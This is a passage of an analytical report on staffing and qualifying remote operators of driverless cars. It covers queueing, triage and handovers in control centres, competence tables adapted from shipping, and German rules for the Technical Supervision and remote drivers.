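The queueing model could not have predicted what happened that evening, because it assumes that requests are independent, and one fire caused thousands of them. Similar events will happen elsewhere, since the vehicles in a fleet share software, a network and often the weather. CMC Markets' *BIDU, PONY and WRD* reports that at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on 1 April 2026, with passengers trapped inside.

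Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and after the outage it gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This is probably more effective than hiring, since no affordable reserve of operators could match a surge of this size, but it addresses only a cause that engineers already know about. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), a Reuters story, Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

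The harm also depends on where cars wait. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that J3016's definition of a minimal risk condition should include a minimum standard, and in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* he cites cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes as part of his case.

### Choosing which car to help first

The queueing formula assumes that cars get help in order of arrival. Triage, which means helping the most urgent cars first, changes which cars wait longest but does not shorten the average wait if all requests take about equally long. When three operators work through 12 waiting cars, the last waits about four minutes. If that car is blocking an ambulance, moving it to the front delays each car it overtakes by about 20 seconds.

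In Wolf and colleagues' scheme, the fleet manager ranks the requests. Tesla uses software to assign them. Aurora lists prioritising among the skills it wants in remote staff. After the power cut, Waymo told the city that it had created a triage-type system. Software can rank cars by location, waiting time and whether anybody is on board, which helps stop operators from choosing the easy cases first.

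In San Francisco, though, it was people outside Waymo who knew which cars mattered most. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. The city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Triage therefore depends on someone answering outside calls and matching "the car on Grant Avenue" to a vehicle in the queue. The hotline needs its own staff because it gets busy at the same time as the rest of the control centre. California law now requires that first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

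The person who ranks requests must also notice when many of them have one cause. For example, someone looking at the whole queue can see that 30 questions about unlit traffic signals come from a power cut, and can ask for a single instruction to the fleet instead of leaving operators to answer them one by one. A triage test should include a few requests of unequal urgency that arrive in a misleading order, and a run of similar requests that a good candidate would report as a single event.

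### Moving from one car to the next

Each time operators switch cars, they have to make sense of a new street. Psychologists have long found that people are slower and make more mistakes just after they change tasks. In the off-road trials, operators took 29 seconds to get oriented when the vehicle explained its problem. If a remote operator takes as long, nearly half of a one-minute request is spent getting oriented.

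An operator who breaks off one request to take another therefore has to spend time getting reoriented on returning. If this happened once in every request, the average handling time would rise from 60 seconds to about 89, and with two operators the average wait would rise from 20 seconds to nearly two minutes. Operators should normally finish with one car before they open the next, and interrupt only for an emergency. They should also check which vehicle they are looking at before they answer, since two stopped cars can look alike on a screen.

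A long queue also tempts operators to rush. An operator who can see eight cars waiting may stop watching the first one too early. Companies may unintentionally add to this pressure by measuring speed. Waymo measures its agents' correctness and handling time, and Motional measures how long its agents take to connect and resolve a request. Speed is worth measuring because it keeps the queue short, but if managers reward it without checking a sample of the answers, operators will probably make more mistakes.

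The evidence on load comes from simulators. People under extra load missed more requests in the ROADS experiment and rated their own awareness lower in the DLR study. Neither experiment kept people busy for a whole shift, so the results show the direction of the effect but little about its size after six hours. A competence requirement should therefore state the load. Choosing a safe route within a minute is a different skill when the next request arrives after ten seconds rather than ten minutes, so candidates should have to demonstrate it at the highest request rate the centre plans to allow.

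### Handing a car to a colleague

Most requests are short enough for one operator to finish. The difficulty comes from long ones, such as a collision or a car waiting for a tow truck. Operators hand these over at the end of a shift, before a break, or when a more senior colleague takes the case. Some also move between cities. Zoox can transfer sessions to another centre, and Waymo reassigns work automatically if a centre fails.

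The colleague who takes over needs to know where the car is, why it stopped, which instructions it has received, what anyone has promised the passenger or the police, and what still needs to be done. The typical error is that each person thinks the other is responsible for the car. To prevent this, the receiver should repeat the main points back and accept the car in the software, and the first operator should stay responsible until then. An automatic transfer passes on the video and the log, but it may lose what the operator noticed without recording, for instance that a man beside the car was becoming angry.

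The rota should leave time for this. The example shifts in Waymo's letter run from 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., so each overlaps the next by an hour. Breaks need cover too. May Mobility gives its staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes they work. If three operators took these breaks in turn, only two would be at their desks for 30 of every 85 minutes, and the average wait in the example would rise from 3 seconds to 20 during each break. A centre that needs three operators at their desks therefore has to schedule a fourth.

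### Calling for more staff

Centre staff have to notice a surge early enough to act. In the 60-car example with three operators, three or more cars would normally be waiting only about 0.3% of the time. After a fourfold surge, the queue would reach that length within about five minutes. Three waiting cars would therefore be a good trigger for calling in help, with few false alarms. Real centres would have to set their own threshold from their records. A formal trigger is better than relying on operators to ask for help, since they may not want to admit they are struggling.

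A fourth operator would let the team barely keep pace with the surge, and a fifth would give it some spare capacity. If extra operators can't start quickly enough, the company can take cars off the road instead. With 30 cars instead of 60, requests would fall to two a minute, and three operators could keep the average wait to 27 seconds. Zoox monitors how busy its operators are in real time and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. Waymo eventually paused its service in San Francisco, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves.

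Taking cars off the road costs money and strands customers, so a supervisor without clear authority will hesitate. A centre should decide in advance who may stop new trips, including overnight, and at what queue length. Supervisors also need to practise the decision, because acting early looks like a mistake when the overload it prevented never happens. At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of operators to vehicles or when it would have more capacity, and its representative had no figure for the extra staff it had hired for surges.

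## Turning tasks into a list of competences

A competence is the knowledge, skill and judgement to do a defined task to a defined standard in defined conditions, so an assessor can check for it. An employer who asks for "good situation awareness" has not yet stated what operators must be able to do, and two assessors could watch the same operator answer the same request and disagree about whether that person has it.

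### From a task to a requirement

To derive competences, the analyst lists the tasks, finds what makes each one hard, and states the knowledge, skill and judgement needed to overcome the difficulty. The analyst then specifies an observable behaviour, the conditions in which the operator must show it, and the minimum acceptable standard.

One small task is checking that the video from a stopped car is live. This is hard because a frozen picture of an empty street looks the same as a live one. The operator has to know where the screen shows the image's age, check it before answering, and be willing to withhold an answer if the image is old. The requirement could be tested by freezing the picture without an alarm during a request from a car on a quiet street. The operator would have to notice before answering, and not release the car, in ten out of ten trials.

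Most of the work in turning a task into competences is finding out why the task is hard. Shi and colleagues use a simplified model of how people process information to divide the operator's thinking into the same three stages as the vehicle's (sense, plan and act). An operator who approves a route into the path of a cyclist may not have seen the cyclist, may have misjudged where the cyclist was heading, or may have clicked the wrong route. Each error needs a different remedy, so a trainer can't tell what to teach from a requirement to "approve safe routes".

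Some difficulties should come off the list at this stage because equipment can remove them. Software can probably detect a frozen picture more reliably than a person. If the centre installs a warning, its operators only need to learn to act on it. The list therefore depends on the workstation, and the centre has to revise it when the workstation changes.

Analysts also need a set of realistic conditions. *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles* catalogues 105 scenarios in which a vehicle might need help, based on interviews with 13 safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre in Birmingham. A robotaxi company would have to add its own scenarios, because a city centre differs from an exhibition site. *Analyzing the Remote Operation Task to Support Highly Automated Vehicles* (2024), by researchers in the European Hi-Drive project,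 suggests core task analysis as another starting point. This method looks for the demands that stay the same across situations.

### Where the existing lists come from

Ideally, analysts would start by watching experienced operators. The main German and British studies each had to use a substitute because the job hardly existed in either country.

Schwindt, Heller and colleagues (2023), in *Who Will Drive Automated Vehicles?*, worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt from a draft of the German law that created the Technical Supervision. They reviewed publications on control centres for automated vehicles, buses, trains and aircraft. They then held a workshop with people who develop automated vehicles and people who design control-centre screens. The result was seven groups of tasks:

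- monitoring the fleet closely enough to notice a message from a vehicle
- releasing manoeuvres and deactivating vehicles
- indirect control, in which the person specifies a manoeuvre and the vehicle carries it out
- direct control, or remote driving
- coordination, such as changing the schedule after a breakdown
- communication with passengers, passers-by and the emergency services
- other tasks, such as documenting incidents

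The workshop divided these tasks between two roles. A Dispatcher monitors, coordinates, communicates and documents, while a Teleoperator releases manoeuvres, controls vehicles and must also be able to talk to people at the scene. Schwindt and colleagues took the abilities for each role largely from related jobs in air and rail transport. Both roles need to spot and identify errors quickly and communicate well. The Dispatcher particularly needs to coordinate processes. The Teleoperator needs to understand a scene quickly from vehicle data, maps and cameras alone, and cope with sudden stress after a long quiet period.

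The division of roles affects who needs which competence. Schwindt and colleagues suggest that, depending on how often vehicles need help, Dispatchers might also release manoeuvres that a vehicle proposes. This would save a handover, but every Dispatcher would have to be able to judge a route. They point out that researchers have barely studied how to transfer a request between Dispatchers and Teleoperators. They also imagine Teleoperators as contractors who serve several companies' fleets. Remote drivers in Germany can no longer work this way because rules in force since December 2025 exclude external service providers, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Germany*.

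In Britain, the transport research company TRL started from two roles inside test vehicles, the safety driver and a test assistant who helps to monitor the surroundings and the system's displays. In *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues (2021) collected the requirements for selecting and training people for these two roles from the literature and interviews, and deduced a remote operator's responsibilities from those requirements. They divided the operator's role into remote assistance and remote control according to how much control the person has over the vehicle. TRL's summary report, *Remote operation of CAVs*, sorts the activities into driving and support.

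This method has the advantage of starting from real jobs that people already train for. Its weakness is that it assumes the job stays much the same when the person leaves the car. *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review article, calls it optimistic to think that remote operators can easily replace safety drivers, arguing that latency, unreliable connections and divided attention make the remote task fundamentally different. A safety driver's duties are still a good guide to what a remote operator should look out for, but not to how hard those things are to see from a desk. They also leave out abilities that nobody in a car needs, such as checking which of several stopped vehicles is on the screen.

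The most direct study of remote driving is Maag, Gary and Neukum's report for BASt, *Kraftfahrzeugführen in Teleoperation* (2025), which set out to define minimum requirements for the fitness, ability and reliability of remote drivers. They found hardly any research on the subject. They also looked at remotely operated ships, trains and aircraft, but thought that little would transfer because the surroundings are so different. Other work has begun to appear. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), for example, cites a 2024 conference paper that reviews operators' competencies and technological support.

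They therefore relied mainly on experts. They compared the legal rules for other kinds of vehicle operation, then interviewed 19 people, mostly from companies and research institutes that work on remote driving, in 13 sessions of about two hours each. The interviews covered three services: car-sharing with delivery to the customer, a city shuttle bus that sometimes needs a remote driver, and a truck that needs one when it leaves its operational design domain on a motorway. Finally, 14 experts discussed draft recommendations at a workshop.

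The interviewees named six competences that a remote driver needs beyond those of an ordinary driver:

- knowledge of the technology, such as the link between vehicle and centre
- controlling a vehicle from a picture on screens, without feeling its motion
- driving with latency
- putting oneself in the position of the vehicle and its surroundings
- working as part of a larger remote operation
- a particular sense of responsibility, with anticipatory driving and awareness of what could go wrong in the system

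This list of subjects is useful, but several items are still too vague to assess. An assessor cannot observe a sense of responsibility, so it has to be specified as a behaviour, such as leaving cyclists as much room when driving from the desk as in a real car. This is worth checking because, according to Maag and colleagues, drivers may attach less importance to their actions when high latency makes the scene seem less real.

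The interviewees agreed much more on the subjects than on the numbers. They proposed minimum ages from 21 to 30, and many could not say how long the initial training should take. Most thought three years of real driving experience would be enough, though some objected that such experience is hard to prove. The workshop's recommendations are therefore informed judgement, and some of the people behind them work for companies that would have to meet the requirements.

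### How shipping does it

Shipping is further ahead because it already describes its jobs this way. The international convention on seafarers' training (STCW) includes tables of the competences each rank must have, and two recent projects have extended the format to ships controlled from shore.

The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), which studied a coastal container ship, a ferry and a bulk carrier. ("MASS" stands for maritime autonomous surface ships.) According to EMSA, more than 40 experts took part in the workshops and interviews, and the study produced 38 process descriptions with competence requirements.

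They first analysed the tasks, recording the information, equipment and people each one involves. Next, they sorted the tasks into monitoring, direct control, tactical control (such as changing speed to arrive on time) and strategic control of the whole fleet. They defined roles only after this sorting, then assigned the tasks to those roles and worked out the staffing.

Sorting tasks before defining roles is the step most worth copying. Direct control requires full concentration on one ship, while monitoring requires an overview of many. Jung and colleagues therefore rule out having the same person berth a ship and watch sensor data from other ships. An employer who starts with job titles can easily overlook conflicts like this.

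The study defines six roles: a fleet supervisor, a senior and a junior navigator, a senior and a junior engineer, and a system administrator. A matrix shows who does each task, who answers for the result, who gives advice and who must be kept informed. When a ship berths, the senior navigator does the work, the fleet supervisor answers for it, and the junior navigator and the harbour pilot advise. In a road version of the matrix, if a car had to cross a solid line, the remote assistant would do the work, the fleet supervisor would answer for it, and passenger support would have to be informed.

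The second project is the UK government's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* of 2025. Its tables list each competence with an identification number, the knowledge or proficiency involved, how to demonstrate it, and the criteria for judging it.

| What the operator must know or do | How an assessor recognises it |
|---|---|
| Explain how to assess the accuracy of information reaching the centre | Assesses information critically before acting, and recognises when it is too poor to act on |
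| Explain the duty to intervene in automated functions | Recognises when intervention is necessary |
| Confirm that there is enough bandwidth for the planned voyage | Stops the job when the vessel needs more than is safely available |
| Recover the vessel from a safe state | Follows the procedure |

Another criterion is that the operator "does not take action based on scanty information". This would carry over well to road vehicles, where a remote assistant should leave the car where it is if the picture does not show enough. The entries on the safe state, the maritime counterpart of a minimal risk condition, are also worth copying as a set, because a driverless car needs somebody who can do all five things they require. The operator must know when a vessel has to enter a safe state, put it there, recognise when it has entered one by itself, know what to do next, and bring it out again.

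The tables for managers cover assigning staff, prioritising tasks, noticing unreliable sensors and scheduling transfers of control. They would need few changes to suit a road fleet's supervisor. A Danube Commission report contains similar standards for remote-control centres on inland waterways.

The British tables list the same four methods of demonstration for almost every entry (an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training or an examination) and accept any one of them. A road version should avoid both weaknesses. A candidate could therefore use a written examination to demonstrate an understanding of the duty to intervene, although the criterion is about recognising when to intervene. A remote assistant may be able to explain the law on school buses and still give a wrong answer about a particular bus.

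The criteria also use words such as "correctly", "promptly" and "adequate" without numbers. Maritime examiners can interpret these words using a long professional tradition of what a competent officer does, but no such tradition exists yet for remote operators of cars. The *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025), from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), requires measurable learning objectives but leaves training providers to supply the numbers.

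The tables in EMSA's *CMOROC Appendix E* have a similar problem. They list what "the operator is able" to do, such as explain how an autonomous ship differs from a conventional one. That explanation is easy to examine, but it doesn't show what the operator does on watch. Jung and colleagues present their curricula as proposals and accept that too little may be known about future demands to write final guidelines.

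### A list for road vehicles

The table below applies the method to the four main roles and shows the type of evidence behind each entry. "Experiment" means researchers measured people doing the task, or a close simulation of it, with road or off-road vehicles. "Expert opinion" means the entry comes from interviews or workshops. "Analogy" means the entry comes from another job or a more general laboratory task.

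| Role | The person… | Conditions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | reports a car that has stopped without asking for help | End of the longest permitted watch, with such events as rare as in service | Analogy: dashcam clips and radar watches |
| Monitor | says that a picture is old or incomplete instead of guessing | Weak connection, no alarm | Analogy: ships |
| Monitor | passes a request to the right colleague and tells the passenger what is happening | Several messages at once | Expert opinion: Schwindt and colleagues |
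| Assistant | describes the scene, including anyone the car could meet, before answering | Unfamiliar street, no view of what happened earlier | Experiment, but only on how long it takes |
| Assistant | enters a usable route in time | Several requests at once | Experiment: simulated road works |
| Assistant | rejects an unsafe route that the software proposes | Nearly all other proposals are sound | Analogy: flight simulation |
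| Assistant | answers as well in a sudden rush as on an ordinary day | Straight after a long quiet period | Analogy: air and rail control |
| Driver | stops at a chosen line without harsh braking | Highest speed the service allows, using only the station's screens and controls | Experiment: trainees in city traffic |
| Driver | slows down as latency grows, and stops in a good place if it continues | Latency that rises and falls | Expert opinion; the slalom tests kept latency constant |
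| Driver | leaves pedestrians and cyclists as much room as in a real car | Routine trip with no incidents | Expert opinion: Maag and colleagues |
| Fleet supervisor | sends help first to the car that is doing the most harm | More cars waiting than free operators | Analogy: ships |
| Fleet supervisor | calls in staff or withdraws cars at an agreed queue length | Surge that builds up over hours | Analogy: call centres |
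| Fleet supervisor | keeps one named person responsible for each car during a handover | Shift change or transfer to another centre | Analogy: ships |

Only three of the thirteen entries rest on experiments, and seven rest on analogy. The experiments mostly cover tasks that are easy to simulate and time, such as clicking a route. They do not cover approving an unsafe route, which is a more dangerous error.

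An analogy with other work can justify a requirement, but it cannot set the standard. In several quite different tasks, people become more reluctant to report things that are rare, so it would be surprising if fleet monitors did not. How many stopped cars a good monitor should catch depends on the screens, the fleet and how long the monitor watches, so each centre has to measure it. A company with limited time should begin with the competences where a mistake could injure someone.

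### Releasing a car to cross a solid line

One entry shows how much detail a usable requirement needs. The car behind the delivery van has proposed a route across the solid centre line, into the oncoming lane and back. Schwindt and colleagues use this kind of case to explain a release.

The operator first decides whether the van is an obstruction. It may be the last vehicle in a queue, or its driver may be walking back to it. The operator then has to know whether the law and the centre's own rules allow the car to cross the line there. A centre might forbid it near a bend or a pedestrian crossing.

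The operator then checks the route. The dangerous places are those the car's cameras cover poorly, such as the space in front of the van, where a pedestrian could step out. The van's door could also open, and a cyclist coming up from behind may already be overtaking the stopped car.

The operator also has to see far enough down the oncoming lane. The distance that must be clear is:

clear distance = speed of oncoming traffic × (time in the oncoming lane + time between the last look and the car setting off + safety margin)

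Suppose the car travels 25 metres in the oncoming lane at 15 km/h, which takes 6 seconds. Adding 2 seconds for the operator to click and the car to start, and 2 seconds as a margin, gives 10 seconds. If oncoming traffic travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second, the road must be clear for 13.9 × 10, or about 139 metres. At 30 km/h the distance is 83 metres, and for somebody speeding at 70 km/h it is 194 metres.

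Cars at these distances are hard to see on a screen. If a camera covers 120 degrees with a picture 1,920 pixels wide, a car 139 metres away is at most about a dozen pixels across. Many operators would miss it, and an operator who cannot see that far should refuse the route or switch to a camera with a narrower view. The analyst also has to ask the vehicle's engineers whether the vehicle keeps checking for oncoming traffic during the manoeuvre, because if it does not, the operator's check is the only one.

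After the release, the operator watches until the car is back in its own lane, keeping the stop command within reach. If a child runs out, the operator should stop the car at once. If a distant vehicle appears when the car is nearly past the van, it is usually better to let the car finish passing, because stopping would leave it standing in that vehicle's path. Few people will be able to choose correctly between stopping and continuing in two seconds unless they have practised it.

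| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Release a stopped car to cross a solid line, pass a stationary obstruction and return to its lane |
| Knowledge | When the law and the centre's rules allow it; whether the car checks for oncoming traffic itself; the clear distance for each speed limit |
| Skill | Finding people and vehicles near the route on the cameras; estimating distance from the map or landmarks; using the stop command without searching for it |
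| Judgement | Whether the obstruction will soon move; when to refuse; whether to stop the car halfway or let it finish |
| Behaviour | Names the obstruction, the nearest people and how far the oncoming lane is clear; releases or refuses; watches until the car is back in its lane |
| Conditions | Simulator, with streets new to the candidate; day, night and rain; another request waiting; a minority of unsafe routes among sound ones |
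| Standard | Releases none of 29 unsafe routes; refuses no more than one sound route in ten; usually decides within a minute of accepting; watches to the end every time |

The one-minute figure in the standard comes from the DLR experiment with the parked vehicle. The company sets the limit on refusing sound routes according to how much delay it will tolerate. The number of unsafe routes is 29 because an operator who would release one in ten has less than a 5% chance of rejecting all 29.

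Even a good candidate who would release only one unsafe route in fifty would fail this standard 44% of the time. A centre could allow a second attempt with new scenes after more practice, but each extra attempt gives a weak candidate another chance to pass by luck.

### A driver, an engineer or neither

A list of competences is not enough to decide whom to recruit. Employers and lawmakers usually also ask for a previous qualification, but they disagree about which one.

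The argument for choosing drivers as operators is that much of the work involves predicting what other road users will do. Maag and colleagues recommend that remote drivers hold a licence for the class of vehicle they control and have at least three years of active experience with that class, so that they know its size and behaviour. One of their interviewees wanted remote drivers to hold licences for nearly all classes, including motorcycles, trucks and buses, so that they would understand other road users. German law now requires three years with a licence, which is easier to prove than three years of driving but is weaker evidence of experience.

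The argument for employing engineers as operators is that they may have to interpret an error message, decide whether a sensor is reliable or judge whether a car can safely restart. Germany's Technical Supervision role has required a technical qualification. But an engineering degree does little to help somebody recognise a school bus or notice a cyclist. Most of the people Maag and colleagues interviewed would not require remote drivers to have any particular school or vocational qualification, although some said trainees need enough ability to complete the course.

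The argument for requiring neither a driving nor an engineering background is that the remote job is new, so experience from another job could be unnecessary or even misleading. For example, someone used to feeling a car brake has to learn to manage without that feeling. Air traffic controllers and railway dispatchers may have more relevant habits for supervising a fleet than drivers or engineers.

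Shipping has the same dispute. Jung and colleagues concluded that remote operators need nearly all the qualifications of a ship's officer, and the British scheme admits only candidates who already hold a seafarer's certificate. Plawenn-Salvini and Gudmestad (2024), in *The professional profile of the remote operator*, object that experienced officers are already scarce and that control centres will make the shortage worse, so they want another source of staff. The maritime rule is also a poor precedent for remote assistants on the road, because a ship's remote navigator may have to take full control of the ship, while many remote assistants can never steer the car.

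The background an operator needs probably differs by task. Remote drivers should be experienced drivers. Assistants who release cars into oncoming traffic have to judge gaps and predict what cyclists will do, so it is reasonable to require driving experience of them too. Engineering knowledge can come from a colleague on call, as in EMSA's model, where engineers and navigators have separate roles. Passenger support and much of the fleet supervisor's work require neither driving experience nor engineering knowledge.

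The simulator studies by Schrank and colleagues and by Colley and colleagues do not settle this, because neither compared people with different backgrounds. A company could make this comparison cheaply by giving drivers, engineers and people with neither background the same training and counting how many unsafe routes each group releases.

Maag and colleagues recommend the medical standard for truck and bus drivers, but some of their interviewees expect physical limitations to matter less at a desk, where the driver does not have to turn to look behind. They therefore also recommend checking whether each medical condition that bars somebody from driving a truck also prevents them from driving remotely, provided that they can still practise regularly in a real vehicle. That requirement would exclude somebody who can operate the desk but cannot drive an ordinary car.

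## How laws and standards specify the operator

Few control centres were running when lawmakers had to decide whom the centres may employ. Lawmakers can write the requirement in four ways. A diploma rule admits only people with a certain degree or certificate. A curriculum rule lists what a training course must cover. A performance rule makes candidates show that they can do the work. A duty on the employer lets it select and train operators itself, but it answers to a regulator for the result.

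These rules give different evidence about whether an operator can release a car past a parked van. A diploma in electrical engineering shows that the operator passed exams in that subject. A course certificate shows that the operator has been taught the rules on solid lines. A performance test can show whether the operator rejects a route into the path of a cyclist, if the test includes one. Under a duty on the company, the regulator sees how the company trains and checks its staff, but may learn about a bad release only after it has happened.

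Requiring a diploma is attractive because an official can check it in a minute, whereas a performance test needs a simulator, a set of scenes and a pass mark. Most laws mix methods, and Germany uses a different mix for each of three groups of staff.

### The engineer in charge

Germany and France were the first European countries to legislate for Level 4 vehicles, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. Since 2021 the German Road Traffic Act has allowed such vehicles in approved operating areas if a Technical Supervision can deactivate them and approve their manoeuvres. The Technical Supervision must be a natural person, not a company.

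The Act gives this person four duties:

- to judge a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes, and release it if it is safe
- to switch off the automated driving system when the vehicle signals that this is necessary
- to assess the vehicle's reports on its own technical condition
- to contact the passengers and make the scene safe when the vehicle is in a minimal risk condition

The duty to release a manoeuvre applies only if the vehicle's data allow the operator to judge the situation. Otherwise, the operator may refuse. None of the four duties requires the operator to watch the vehicle constantly.

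The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (the transport ministry) sets the conditions for holding the role in its *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV, 2022). Section 14 requires a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering. The person must also have completed the manufacturer's training for the vehicle, hold a driving licence for its class and be reliable. The authority judges reliability from a certificate of good conduct and the person's driving records. Anyone with more than three penalty points fails, although German drivers lose their licence only at eight.

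When applying for an operating area, the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it and answers for it, declares that the staff meet these conditions. The keeper must report all new or replacement staff without delay. The authority may check at any time, and must withdraw its approval if the conditions are no longer met.

With the keeper's consent, the Technical Supervision may use helpers to answer some requests. Helpers do not need a degree, but they must have at least three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must train them at least once a year, and the training ends with a practical test that includes simulated malfunctions. Helpers who release manoeuvres or drive the vehicle manually also need a licence for its class.

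Oddly, the law applies its best check of performance only to the junior staff. A helper who approves a car's manoeuvre past a van must take a practical test every year. The engineer may approve the same manoeuvre, but section 14 requires only that the engineer once completed the manufacturer's training. The section also sets no limit on how many helpers or vehicles one engineer may supervise.

Before ending a minimal risk condition, in which the vehicle has stopped, the Technical Supervision must investigate what triggered it and whether it was necessary, and record the result. If a defect was the cause, a person must drive the vehicle manually until it is repaired. If the stopped vehicle endangers traffic, it must be removed first and the investigation done afterwards from the stored data.

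The rule guards against the likely error of restarting a car because the road looks clear, without finding out why it stopped. Following the rule also takes time. If one request in ten needed five extra minutes for the investigation and the record, the average handling time would rise from 60 to 90 seconds, enough to cause long waits in the earlier example with two operators. A company that based its staffing on the time needed to click "release" would therefore have too few operators.

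### The remote driver

Germany's remote driving ordinance, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (the federal law gazette) and in force since 1 December 2025, sets a curriculum for remote drivers. Its requirements for them differ in almost every respect from those for the Technical Supervision.

| | Technical Supervision | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Engineering degree or technician's certificate | None |
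| Minimum age | None in section 14 | 21 |
| Driving licence | For the vehicle's class | For the vehicle's class, held without a break for three years |
| Health | No separate standard in section 14 | Standard for drivers who carry passengers, plus hearing and screen vision |
| Penalty points | No more than three | No more than three |
| Training | By the manufacturer, content open | By the keeper, eleven topics |
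| Employer | The keeper appoints the person | The keeper must employ the person |
| Vehicles at once | No limit in section 14 | One |

German law thus requires more formal education of the Technical Supervision, who approves a manoeuvre, than of the remote driver, who carries it out with a steering wheel. The reason is probably historical. The Technical Supervision looks after a vehicle that drives itself, so the requirements resemble those for the people who maintain it, while the remote driver is legally a driver, so the requirements are based on driving licence law.

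The course must cover at least these topics:

- the safety of other road users, including how a situation looks from their position
- the safety and comfort of people in the vehicle, also from their position
- the law, technology, roles and procedures of remote driving, including taking over and handing back control
- the parts and operation of the driver's station
- the causes and effects of latency, and how a driver compensates for it
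- the data connection and the video, and how they can fail
- the effects of working in a virtual scene, including cybersickness
- workload, situation awareness and their effects on safety
- communication with colleagues, passengers, other road users and the police
- driving in the traffic, light and weather that the job involves
- safety checks before, during and after a drive

The ordinance's eleven topics resemble the competences that remote driving experts named to Maag and colleagues, and they cover most of the difficulties that researchers have found. The ordinance does not set a number of hours, a distance or an exam, and a driver counts as qualified after taking part in the course. The course's stated purpose is to demonstrate safe driving, but the ordinance does not define how a trainee demonstrates it. Vay's trainees needed about 400 kilometres before the rate of safety driver interventions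 levelled off, but a company could cover all eleven topics in a course that gives each trainee about 40 kilometres.

The ordinance partly makes up for this with checks after the course. The keeper must regularly check that each driver still drives safely, by riding along, reviewing recordings or using a simulator, and may not use a driver who fails. The keeper must also retrain drivers when the technology or the operation changes. These checks are the closest German law comes to a performance rule for remote drivers, but "regularly" could mean monthly or every three years, and the keeper decides what counts as safe.

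The health rules suit the work better than a general medical would. Drivers must be able to make out the relevant information on the station's screens, where a distant car may be only a dozen pixels wide. The rules also exclude anyone with a hearing loss of 60% or more in either ear, which fits the requirement that the station play sound from the street.

Drivers must also follow the existing rules on driving and rest times. Those rules apply mainly to trucks and buses, so they give little protection to remote drivers of small cars. Lawmakers wrote them for people in a cab, so they do not account for cybersickness or the effort of judging depth from a screen.

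Lawmakers presented the ordinance as an experiment, and it expires on 30 November 2030. Each vehicle keeper must have independent researchers evaluate the effects on traffic, the effects on the remote driver and whether the requirements make sense. Interim reports are due every year, and the final report is due 36 months after the vehicle is registered. The final report on a vehicle registered after November 2027 would therefore be due after the ordinance expires. Lawmakers deciding on a successor will have to rely on interim reports and on final reports from the earliest services.

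### The dispute over the degree

German industry objects mainly to the requirements for the Technical Supervision. Bitkom, an association of more than 2,300 digital companies, argues in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that a general degree does not prove that somebody can work safely with a particular automated driving system. It adds that section 14 treats several jobs as one, and so demands degrees for support work that has little to do with engineering. In its view, the rule shuts out qualified people and burdens companies without measurably improving safety.

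The research service cites a 2024 study by the Fraunhofer institute IAO in which other companies also considered the requirements for Technical Supervision and maintenance staff too high.

The first part of Bitkom's argument is sound, because only one of the four duties in the Road Traffic Act, assessing technical reports, clearly draws on an engineering education. Approving a manoeuvre depends on judging traffic well, and none of the simulator studies tested whether engineers do this better than other people.

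Requiring a degree can exclude people who could do the job and admit people who could not. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people apply, 50 of them could learn to judge routes safely, and 20 have an engineering degree. If the degree is unrelated to judging routes, the rule admits ten capable applicants and ten incapable ones, and rejects 40 capable ones. If engineers are much better at it and 16 of the 20 are capable, the rule still rejects 34 capable applicants and admits four incapable ones. In both cases the company needs a test of route judgement, and once it has one, the degree adds little.

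The claim that the rule makes staff scarce is weaker, because the number of engineers needed depends on who answers the vehicles' requests. Staffing one post around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week. If one engineer on duty may supervise a room of helpers, a fleet of any size needs about five engineers, plus cover for holidays and illness. If everyone who releases a manoeuvre had to be an engineer, an operation the size of Waymo's would need almost 300.

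Section 14 supports the first reading because it expressly mentions helpers who release manoeuvres. Bitkom does not discuss how far this provision eases the problem. On this reading, the degree rule burdens a village with three shuttles much more than a company with 3,000 robotaxis, because both need the same handful of engineers. An authority that interprets the rule more strictly could still cause the shortage.

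An engineer would also be useful somewhere in the centre. When a car has stopped, the Technical Supervision must establish whether a defect was the cause, and a wrong conclusion can put a faulty car back on the road. Few people have experience with a technology's faults in its first years, so general training is a reasonable substitute. But an engineer on call could check for defects without releasing any manoeuvres.

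Bitkom's second demand is that an organisation should be able to hold the role, with its employees dividing the duties between them. Bitkom cites Britain's licensed operator as a model. This arrangement would suit a real centre, where one person answers requests while another talks to passengers and a third deals with the police.

The argument for naming a person is that someone on duty then has both the authority and the legal duty to stop a vehicle, even when the company would prefer to keep it moving. An employee who shares the role with 50 others may assume that someone else will act. German law could keep this advantage and address most of Bitkom's concern by letting the organisation hold the role but requiring it to name a person in charge of each shift, with the authority to withdraw vehicles during a surge.

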